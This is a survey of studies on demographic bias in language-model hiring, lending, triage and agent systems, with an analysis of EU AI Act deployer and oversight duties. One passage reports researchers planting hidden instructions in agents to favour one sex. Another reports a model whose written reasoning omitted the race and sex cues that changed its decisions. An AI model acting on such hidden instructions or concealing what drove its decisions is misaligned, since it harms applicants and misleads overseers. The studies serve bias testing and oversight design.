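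None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to remove the old bias first overshot and then improved, but their experiment did not test this. The experiment was also very simple, giving the models little more about each job than its title, employer and location, and requiring a one-word answer.

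Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding details about the employer to a prompt can bias a model's hiring decisions. They used 111 real CVs from information technology, changed the names, and told each model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, there was almost no gap between Black and white applicants. When they added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, grew from 2 points to 11.

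When the researchers asked the three commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Deleting the references to diversity in Meta's description, an obvious possible cause, made little difference.

A recruiter would not have noticed the bias from reading the models' written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

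Morla and colleagues found much smaller effects. They collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on invented profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile appeared under six kinds of name. Of 34 combinations of model, field and instructions, four showed a consistent difference between groups, all in hiring. White male names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. These gaps are well within the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

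An earlier draft of their paper reported a substantial disparity because of a statistical mistake that a software firm could easily repeat. The draft compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two repeated runs. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores, so a perfectly fair model would have seemed biased.

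The hiring studies conflict less than they appear to. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 0.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Morla and colleagues found no reliable gap for Haiku, but they used only 24 profiles, far too few to detect an effect that small. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only with company descriptions or strict selection, which the other two studies left out. For models released since 2024, the three studies mostly agree that the gap favours women or Black applicants. That is also unequal treatment, so the firm still has a problem.

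All three studies used American names, which are a poor guide to how a model would treat an applicant called Fatima in Lyon.

### CVs written by AI

A model's assessment may also depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the CV. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) took 2,245 human-written CVs from before generative AI became common and compared them with equivalent versions written by language models. It found that a model can favour its own writing when it evaluates candidates. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a related preference that does not depend on the candidate's quality.

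A test that changes only the name on a CV would miss this preference, because both copies have the same author. Using a particular chatbot is not a protected characteristic, but the preference could still disadvantage older applicants if they used chatbots less. Neither study establishes that it does.

### Credit

In lending, some of the clearest evidence of bias concerns a step before the decision. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as assistants to mortgage officers. The researchers inserted transfers into bank statements, varied only the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits "could be of foreign origin". The models picked out 15.7 per cent of transfers from senders with English names and 74.0 per cent of those from senders with other names.

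Script explained much of the difference. The rate was 92.4 per cent for names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9 per cent for the same names in Latin letters. GPT-5.5 flagged 70 per cent of personal names in those three scripts, and none after the researchers transliterated them.

The wording of the question partly explains this answer, since it was about what *could* be foreign, and Arabic script on an American bank statement is at least weak evidence. The test also used only ten personal names per language. Still, a loan officer who relied on the list might ask for extra paperwork from a borrower whose aunt has an Arabic name. Toles and colleagues did not measure whether the label changed any loan decision.

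Tests of the final decision look more reassuring. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with the same credit score, income and loan but typically Black or white names. It found that the decisions were fair even though the models' internal representations were biased. Morla and colleagues also found no reliable gap in lending, but they had only 12 profiles and could have missed a moderate gap. A lender that tested only approvals might therefore overlook unequal scrutiny earlier in the process.

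### Health care

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises one of the largest paired tests, by Omar and colleagues (2025). They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, varying the patient's characteristics but not the clinical facts, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models.

Omar and colleagues found that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients as for other patients. The models sent patients labelled as Black or homeless towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than they sent the comparison group. They recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. Clinical guidelines did not support these differences, although homelessness could reasonably affect a discharge plan.

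In health care, it is harder than in hiring to tell which group a difference in recommendations favours, because more treatment is not always better. The direction of the difference also varies by task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women. Models that perform well can still be biased. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models were more robust than older machine learning methods in emergency triage, but showed biases across combinations of sex and race.

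Morla and colleagues found no reliable differences in triage. One likely reason is that they changed only names, whereas Omar and colleagues stated the patient's characteristics outright. The main model in Morla's study also sent few borderline cases for urgent attention, which left little room for a name to change the result.

### Agents that use tools

The most informative test of a working agent comes from radiology. In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) studied an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays by calling tools, for example to classify images or outline organs. They ran it with five language models on 4,500 questions about real patients. The questions had correct answers, so the researchers could compare error rates, which is not possible with a name test.

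With one of the models, Qwen3-VL, the agent's overall accuracy differed by only about 2 points between patients under 60 and older patients. But the gap was 21 points (confidence interval 9 to 34) on a measure that compares the kinds of error made for each group. Because this measure cannot fall below zero, chance alone produces some gap, though probably not one this large.

Xu and colleagues found some disparities that appeared only in the agent's intermediate steps, not in its final answers. When the agent used the organ-outlining tool, the accuracy gap between groups reached 50 points in the worst case. The agent was also more likely to repeat calls to a tool that locates findings in the image when the patient was older or male. But the patients had different X-rays, so some of the extra calls may have had good medical reasons.

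Nobody appears to have published a similar test of a recruitment agent. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026, a different Gao and Jiang from those above) comes closest. It compared a single model reading a CV and a job advert with two agents, one for the employer and one for the candidate, that question each other before deciding. The study used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 600 invented pairs of CVs and jobs.

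The choice of procedure changed which applicants passed. Gao and Jiang adjusted the pass mark so that the single call and the two agents let through similar numbers of borderline applicants. GPT-5.5 then consistently passed 43 with the single call and 36 with the two agents, but only 24 applicants were in both groups. Gao and Jiang did no demographic analysis and warn that their CVs are unsuitable for one. Even so, a firm that tested one procedure for bias could hardly assume that the result held for the other.

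### Does bias grow from step to step?

Simply telling a model to behave more like an agent does not seem to increase bias. Morla and colleagues asked their models to reason first, to imagine a debate between two reviewers, or to say whether they wanted more information. The gaps between groups did not steadily grow, and the main model did not reliably ask for more information about one group than another. But each test used a single request to the model and ran no tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about bias from search results or accumulated errors.

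Bias in a model's summary of a CV can affect later decisions that rely on it. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studied how an applicant's name affects these summaries. In one pair of summaries, GPT-4o-mini linked one applicant's background to a "collaborative and innovative" workplace and the other's to a "collaborative and communicative" one. The paper presents this pair as an example of a large difference, so it is not typical. If a ranking agent reads only such summaries, hiding the name from it does not remove the differences the name has already caused.

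The evidence on agents that read one another's answers is mixed. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) tested chains of four agents that chose among three people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. Each agent saw the reasoning of those before it, and the choices became more lopsided along the chain. Giving the agents different roles did not stop this. But the study's main measure counts any strong preference as bias, even a justified one, and it tested old models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

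*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) used data with known outcomes instead. Groups of three models debated whether people would repay a loan or earned more than $50,000. The typical debate slightly reduced the gap between the models' accuracy for men and for women, by about 8 per cent for loans and 3 per cent for income, but a few debates made it much wider. In one group, each model had a gap of about 11 points when it worked alone, and the group had a gap of more than 13. The income test included only 488 people, so a handful of changed answers could account for that increase. The paper's broader finding, that the bias of individual models does not predict the bias of the group, rests on 20 such groups.

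In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave some agents hidden instructions to favour one sex in borderline cases, then had the system predict which students would pass a course. They calculated a bias score by adding the fall in predicted failures for the favoured group to the rise for the other group. With Gemini 3, biasing each of three agents separately produced scores of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.01, while biasing all three at once produced 0.37, about twice the sum of the separate scores.

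Wu and colleagues conclude that agents amplify one another's bias, but their figures clearly support this only for Gemini 3. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6+, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects (0.09 against 0.18 for Claude), and for GPT-5.4 the difference was within the margin of error. The bias was also planted through instructions, so the results show how bias would spread if it were present but don't measure how biased an ordinary agent is.

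The case that memory makes agents more biased is mostly an argument about how this could happen. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) points out that an agent with long-term memory absorbs conversations in which users present their prejudices as personal history. For example, a recruiter might remark that the last two parents they hired "never settled in". The recruiter's firm could test how much such remarks change a shortlist by ranking the same applicants with and without the remarks in the agent's memory.

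### How well do the remedies work?

Telling a model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy but the least dependable. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions of the instruction, from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. On average, the instructions kept the gap close to zero in simple prompts but failed once the researchers added company details. A firm that tested its anti-bias instruction only on CVs, without those details, would probably conclude that it worked.

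Removing names from CVs did not stop models from responding to other clues. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs, and the models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges. College reputation might explain part of this preference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs that kept subtle social and cultural markers, and found that bias persisted. Its demographic groups were based on Singapore's census. Such social and cultural markers are hard to remove without deleting relevant experience.

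The most successful remedy changes the model's internal representations. Karvonen and Marks fed each model texts that differed only in race or sex and recorded the numbers, called activations, that it computed internally. The difference between the two groups' averages gives a direction along which the model represents that characteristic. While the model reads a CV, the researchers move every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

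> v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 2 and 4, then b is 3, and a CV at 3.8 moves to 3. Everything unrelated to u stays the same.

This method kept the gap below 2.5 points in every realistic test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue was a college, even though the researchers had derived the directions from simple invented texts. Two of the four models lost less than half a point on a general knowledge test, but another lost 3.7 points. The method covered only two races and two sexes, and it would not remove a bias that nobody had thought to look for.

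It also requires access to the model's internals, so the software firm would have to switch to an open model or persuade the model company to make the change.

Other remedies filter or check the models' output. Toles and colleagues had models rate their confidence in each transaction they listed, then kept only the transactions with the highest ratings. This cut the average gap between English and other personal names from 58 to 33 points. The gap disappeared for GPT-5.5 but was still 32 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the student experiment, Wu and colleagues added a conventional statistical model and sent disagreements to a judging agent. This reduced the effect of one biased agent by 74 per cent on average, but gave much less protection with Gemini 3 when the judge was also biased.

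Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, suggest that an agent can reduce some explicit racial bias by looking up reference material (retrieval) before it ranks possible diagnoses. Their evidence comes from benchmark cases, not real patients.

### Which models and groups remain untested?

None of these tests of demographic bias covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models in early December 2026. Morla and colleagues tested a Fable model, but their records do not identify the version. The newest OpenAI model in the name tests is GPT-5.5, which was tested only on mortgage questions. Because the direction of hiring bias reversed within about a year, results for an older model are weak evidence about its successor.

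The gaps in which groups are studied are at least as serious. The main hiring experiments test for bias by race and sex, but not by age, disability or religion. Researchers could add age fairly easily by changing the dates on a CV. But the two applicants would then also differ in experience, so the researchers would have to decide how much of any difference in outcomes this could justify.

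## What must the deployer do while the agent is in use?

Most published bias tests examine an AI system by itself. An employer that uses the recruitment agent adds its own vacancies, files and recruiters, which can reduce the agent's bias or increase it. Article 26 of the AI Act makes the employer responsible for its part in this. Like the other high-risk rules for Annex III uses, it applies from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

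### Instructions and overseers

Under the duty described on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer must take technical and organisational measures to use the agent as its instructions require. If the instructions allow scores to be compared only within one vacancy, the employer cannot use last spring's scores to fill a new post. It could hide old scores from recruiters (a technical measure) or forbid recruiters to use them (an organisational measure). An employer that departs far enough from the instructions may become the agent's provider.

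The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter may have the training to understand the agent but lack authority, because rejecting its shortlist requires a manager's consent, and lack support, because each vacancy must be filled within ten days. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, and the Act sets no minimum number of overseers.

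The deployer must also give workers and applicants the notices at this stage. A public authority must also check that the agent is in the EU database. If the agent is missing, the authority must not use it and must tell the provider or distributor.

### What is "input data" when the agent fetches its own?

Under Article 26(4), the employer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's intended purpose, to the extent that the employer controls those data. Article 3(33) defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by" an AI system and used to produce its output. Input data therefore include both the CVs that a recruiter uploads and the web pages and search results that the agent fetches.

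An employer that connects the agent to a database controls that data in any ordinary sense, because it has decided what the agent can read there. The employer might still argue that it controls only what it uploads.

| Data | What the employer usually controls | What it usually does not |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | The questions on the form and where it advertises | What applicants write |
| Its own files | Which folders and databases the agent can open | Little |
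| Job boards and search services | Which ones the agent uses, if the software firm offers a choice | The order of the results |
| Another company's skills test | Whether to use the test | How that company scores it |

Many organisations don't know what their AI systems can access. In discussions reported in *The FRIA is coming* (Kumar, 2026), privacy, security and compliance teams could usually describe the model, the seller and the intended use, but were much less certain whether the system could search email or personnel files once someone had connected it. In hiring, an agent with access to personnel files could find out that an internal candidate took four months of sick leave.

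A single document can be "relevant", but one CV cannot be "sufficiently representative" of a population, so that test fits the pool of people the agent considers. If the employer lets the agent search only one engineering school's alumni network, the candidates will have similar ages and backgrounds however fairly the agent ranks them. Article 4a lets the employer use sensitive data to check for this kind of problem.

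These rules may leave no one responsible for some of the data. The employer does not control how a search service ranks its results, and Article 10 does not cover those results, so only the provider's general duty to manage risks remains.

### When must the employer stop using the agent?

The employer must monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions, and what it has to do next depends on what it finds:

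- It passes relevant information to the provider, which must monitor its systems after release. An example would be that the agent often misreads scanned CVs.
- If it has reason to consider that using the agent as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
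- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the agent could qualify even if it injures no one.

The threshold for suspension is low, since it requires only a "reason to consider" that the agent "may" present a risk. One applicant's complaint that the agent lost a column of her CV is probably not enough. But if a recruiter then finds that the same fault affects a CV template popular in one country, the employer has reason to think that the agent disadvantages people from that country.

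An agent may keep working after its browser tab is closed, because it may have searches scheduled and emails waiting to go out. To suspend it, the employer should therefore cut off its access to the mail server, calendar and applicant database. The employer also needs another way to fill its vacancies, because it will be very reluctant to suspend the agent if it no longer has staff who can read 400 CVs.

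Finally, the employer must keep the logs it controls for as long as the provider must keep its own, normally at least six months. Six months may be too short to protect the employer. In France, for example, people can generally sue for compensation up to five years after discovering discrimination at work or in recruitment. If the software firm holds the logs, the employer should arrange to export them before the contract ends.

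Banks and insurers that must follow EU financial rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by following those rules, and they keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

The employer can oversee the agent only as far as the software firm's design allows. Article 14 requires the firm, as provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. It must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that sends rejections by itself needs more oversight than one that only drafts them.

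The provider can build oversight measures into the agent or specify measures for the employer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to:

- understand what the agent can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the agent, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
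- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last two are harder for an agent than for software that only displays a score. If a recruiter moves the applicant in 61st place onto the shortlist, the agent may already have given away her interview slot and recorded her as unsuitable in the applicant database. To reverse its output, someone has to find and correct those steps too. Similarly, if someone presses the stop button after the agent has sent 120 of 395 rejection emails, 275 people are still waiting. A safer design would hold all the emails until the ranking is complete and someone has approved it.

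Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it surprising that the Act names only automation bias, since overseers are likely to have other biases too. They also point out that the duty is only to enable awareness of the bias, and that it falls on the provider. Automation bias depends partly on the system's design, but also on the people who use it and the organisation they work for. The provider can put a warning on the screen but has no control over working conditions such as how much time a recruiter has.

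Article 26(2) partly fills this gap, because an employer that allows ten seconds per application is hardly giving its overseers the "necessary support". But the provision does not mention automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect the awareness duty to be difficult to enforce. To prove that a recruiter relied too much on the agent, an authority would need to know what the right decision was, and many hiring decisions have no single right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

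### Do people correct biased advice?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this with 528 people in the United States. Participants read a job description and five CVs, then had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were similarly well-qualified men. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one group by two to one.

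Each participant did this four times, first without advice and then with each of three sets of AI recommendations. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so they knew exactly how biased each set was. They based the moderate bias on how three language models ranked similar CVs. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
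|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. When the bias was total, they resisted a little, and slightly more for low-paid jobs. The figures at the two extremes for those jobs were 85 and 14 per cent. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended no white candidates for a well-paid job, these participants' chance of favouring white candidates was still about 45 percentage points lower than without advice.

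These results do not show that people would follow an AI against their own clear judgement. The qualified candidates were about equally good, and the AI never recommended the unqualified one, so following its advice did not mean choosing a clearly worse candidate. Each participant also saw only two biased lists, too few to reveal a pattern. However, the researchers excluded the 15 per cent of rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, treating this as inattention, whereas an employer cannot exclude the decisions its recruiters make when inattentive.

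In another experiment, professionals did no better at telling good advice from bad. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were equally likely to follow a fair AI and a discriminatory one. In an early account of the project, the European Commission (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. The European Commission (2025) later added that fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

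A useful overseer has to accept good advice and reject bad advice, and neither group in the two experiments did that reliably. One group copied the AI, and the other mostly disregarded it.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced fairer lists by gender than automatic matching did, especially when they deliberated more. However, these recruiters were making their own lists rather than checking lists made by a machine.

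The effect may also depend on the model. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), people chose candidates from written biographies and could decide whether to use a model's suggestions. Some models reduced the bias in the joint decisions and others increased it. An employer therefore cannot work out the bias of its hiring process by testing the agent and its recruiters separately.

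### What this means for overseeing the recruitment agent

A single shortlist gives even a conscientious recruiter too little evidence to detect bias when approving it. The employer should therefore make a specific person responsible for comparing selection rates across many vacancies.

How recruiters check applications probably matters too. Recruiters' own lists were fairer than automatic ones, so it makes sense for them to assess a sample of applicants before they see the agent's scores. None of these experiments tested that arrangement directly, but it takes little effort to try.

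The employer must also look at people the agent rejected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, gives the example of a system that scores video interviews from 0 to 100. The framework identifies unfairly low scores as the main risk. But the outcomes it lists are the time to hire and the later performance of those hired, neither of which would reveal a good applicant whom the system wrongly rejected.

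The next table estimates how much staff time these checks would take for an employer with 50 vacancies a year, 400 applicants per vacancy and 30 tool calls per applicant. It allows ten seconds to approve a tool call, three minutes to check an application against the agent's findings, and one minute to read a CV. Only the last figure comes from research. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, to match real screening.

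| Arrangement | Work per vacancy | Time per vacancy | Time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 12,000 tool calls | 33 hours 20 minutes | 1,667 hours |
| Read every CV before any rejection | 400 CVs | 6 hours 40 minutes | 333 hours |
| Approve at set points | Criteria and standard emails (15 minutes), then 40 applications | 2 hours 15 minutes | 113 hours |
| Review afterwards | 20 applications | 1 hour | 50 hours |

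Approving every action is probably the worst choice, even though it sounds the safest. It would take roughly one full-time employee, who would click "approve" 600,000 times a year. Most requests would be for steps like "open file 212", which would not show whether the agent was treating applicants fairly.

Approval at set points involves people where their judgement matters. A recruiter would check the criteria before the search starts, then check 40 applications before any rejection goes out. These could be the five on the shortlist, the 15 ranked next, and 20 chosen at random from the other 380. The applicant in 61st place would have only a one in 19 chance of a human check. The employer could improve her chances by also checking applications with warning signs, such as a CV from which the agent extracted very little text.

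Reviewing decisions afterwards takes little effort and can find widespread faults, but it comes too late for some applicants. If a fault affects 2 per cent of applications and the deployer checks a random sample of 20 for each vacancy, the first sample has about a 33 per cent chance of including an affected application. Over ten vacancies the chance rises to 98 per cent, but by then the agent has rejected all the affected applicants. Later review suits steps that are easy to undo, such as booking a meeting room.

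Reading every CV protects individuals best and makes it easier to argue that the decisions are not fully automated under the GDPR, but it repeats much of the work the employer bought the agent to avoid. For most vacancies, human review at set points combined with regular comparisons of selection rates is a reasonable compromise. Article 14 prescribes none of these arrangements, so the software firm has to specify what oversight its agent needs and the employer has to provide the people to do it.

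### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights?

Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using the system. Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, places this duty on two groups. The first is public bodies and private entities that provide public services, for any high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The second is deployers of systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

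A private employer that uses a hiring agent is normally in neither group. Recruitment is in point 4 of Annex III, while the credit and insurance uses are in point 5. A supermarket chain therefore needs no assessment for its hiring agent, but a city council that uses one must do an assessment.

The position is less clear for a private hospital that uses an agent to recruit nurses. Recital 96 mentions health care, education, social services and housing as areas in which private entities may provide public services. The duty in Article 27 depends on what kind of organisation the deployer is, so the hospital would probably have to assess the agent even though recruitment is not itself a public service.

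The wording is also imprecise for banks. On a literal reading, a bank that uses a credit-scoring system is a "deployer" of it and might have to assess all its other Annex III systems too. The legislators more likely meant only the credit-scoring system, since they listed specific uses instead of naming banks and insurers.

The assessment has six parts. The right-hand column shows what a city council might write about the recruitment agent.

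| Required content | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The agent finds and ranks candidates; a panel interviews five |
| How long and how often | Two years, about 50 vacancies a year |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and people found online, including disabled and older people |
| Specific risks of harm to them | Low scores for career breaks; misread foreign qualifications |
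| Human oversight measures | A recruiter checks 40 applications before any rejection |
| What happens if the risks materialise | The council suspends ranking, reassesses those affected and handles complaints |

The council must complete the assessment before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one carried out by the provider. It must update the information when any of the six parts changes. Connecting the agent to a new source of candidates would probably require an update, because it changes who is affected.

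The Digital Omnibus on AI made it easier to avoid duplicate paperwork. Previously, the fundamental rights impact assessment had to "complement" any data protection impact assessment the deployer had already made under the GDPR. Deployers can now refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them in (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*).

### The draft template

The AI Office must provide a template questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments. It published a draft on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the six parts of Article 27. An accompanying draft notice explains who must make an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the template.

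Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try it on one of their own systems. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that deployers must use the final version, which will become an online tool. They must use it because Article 27(3) requires them to submit the completed template to the authority.

The consultation meets one demand from ENNHRI (2025), the network of European national human rights institutions, which had asked for meaningful public consultation on the template and guidance on how to carry out assessments. But public consultation on the template does not replace consulting the people a particular system affects. Recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders in the assessment itself, and *Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory process for doing so. Article 27 does not require this, so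 the city council could complete its assessment without speaking to any jobseekers.

### Should private employers have to make the assessment?

Oddly, Article 27 requires a small town to assess the recruitment agent before using it to hire one gardener, but lets a supermarket chain use it on 200,000 applicants without an assessment. In its 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament wanted to impose the duty on all deployers of Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure, but the final law is much narrower.

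One defence of the duty's scope is that public bodies have special power over people and must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights directly. A person who needs housing benefit, for example, cannot apply to a competing council. This explains why the duty covers public bodies but not why it excludes large employers, since jobseekers also have little choice about which hiring software assesses them. The legislators evidently did not consider public power essential, because they also applied the duty to private lenders and insurers.

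The council's assessment under Article 27 must cover where it advertises, who applies and how rushed its recruiters are. The software provider also has to assess risks to fundamental rights, but it doesn't know these facts, so its assessment can't replace the council's.

Private employers will still usually need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR if their agent systematically evaluates applicants. The assessment must cover risks to people's rights and freedoms, not just their privacy, and Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the employer to use the provider's instructions when preparing it. A careful employer's assessment could address much the same issues as a city council's.

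The market surveillance authority receives the council's results automatically. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an employer has to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk would remain after its safeguards, so an employer that wrongly believes its safeguards work will not report anything.

Article 2(11), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI. A national law could therefore require employers to assess agents that manage their staff. It is less clear whether the provision also covers external applicants.

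### How well do organisations assess these risks?

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden for its report *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025). The report covers asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, including systems for job applications and for deciding eligibility for a disability pension.

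Many interviewees did not know how to assess or reduce the risks systematically. Providers were generally aware of privacy, data protection and discrimination, but many overlooked other rights. For example, providers of systems that test children's reading often failed to consider the right to education. The provider of a hiring agent could similarly overlook the freedom to choose an occupation, or freedom of expression if the agent reads applicants' social media posts.

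FRA also found that methods of reducing risk were fragmented and unproven. Many providers relied on human oversight, although overseers may trust a system too much or miss its mistakes. The hiring experiments support that concern. A council could correctly complete the oversight part of the template by writing "a recruiter approves every shortlist", yet do almost nothing about bias.

FRA's interviews cannot show how common these failings are, and they were finished before the Omnibus proposal of November 2025, at a time when deployers had no official template to follow. A questionnaire should at least stop organisations from forgetting whole categories of people or risks. But it cannot show which safeguards work, so FRA wants the Commission and member states to fund studies and tests of them. FRA also wants independent bodies with enough money, staff and expertise in fundamental rights to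 check what organisations say about themselves.

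## What changes in employment, finance, health care and public services?

Employers, banks, hospitals and public authorities were subject to other laws before the AI Act. Some of these laws add to the Act's duties, and others replace them. Many of these laws apply now, but the Act's high-risk rules will not apply for at least a year.

### Employment: the works council

The Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. National law often gives them more power. In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the agreement of the works council (a body elected by the staff) before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

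The logs that the AI Act requires could give the works council a say over the recruitment agent, even though the agent assesses applicants and not staff. A good log records, for example, that a recruiter approved a shortlist after 90 seconds, which is information about the recruiter's performance. The works council might agree to the agent on condition that the employer uses these entries to investigate faults but not to appraise recruiters.

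A German works council must also approve any guidelines for selecting staff. Since 2021 this has expressly included guidelines drawn up with the help of AI. If the agent turns a short job description into weighted criteria that the employer then uses for every similar vacancy, the council could argue that the criteria are such a guideline.

French employers must consult their works council before introducing new technology, though the council cannot veto it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend its new AI tools until the consultation was over, although the company had described their use as a pilot. These rights apply whether or not a system is high-risk, so they also cover a general office agent.

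### Employment: the Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, assign tasks, set pay and dismiss them, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, directly regulates this use of algorithms. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes the directive's rules as the EU's first duties on algorithmic transparency. The rules cover automated monitoring and decision systems whether or not the systems use AI, and most of them protect self-employed people as well as employees.

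A platform must tell people which of their actions it monitors, what kinds of decisions its systems take or support, and the main factors in those decisions, with their relative importance. Job applicants must get this information before the selection procedure begins. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect people, with workers' representatives taking part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, it must act, and must change the system or stop using it where necessary.

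The Directive also bans some uses of data that the AI Act allows. The Act prohibits systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Directive forbids platforms from using automated systems to process any personal data about a person's emotional or psychological state. An agent that looked for signs of frustration in couriers' text messages would probably fall outside the Act's ban, because written words are not biometric data, but it would violate the Directive.

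Suppose a food delivery platform has an agent that assigns orders and handles complaints. A courier has declined nine of the last 20 orders, and two customers have reported missing meals. The agent proposes to suspend the courier's account. Article 10 of the Directive requires a human to make that decision. The courier must receive written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The courier can also request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

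The AI Act requires human oversight of such an agent but does not require a person to make the decision. The Directive does require a person to decide, but does not specify how much thought they must give it. If a manager approves 60 suspensions in ten minutes, a court could well apply the Court of Justice's reasoning on credit scores in *SCHUFA* and find that the agent made the decisions.

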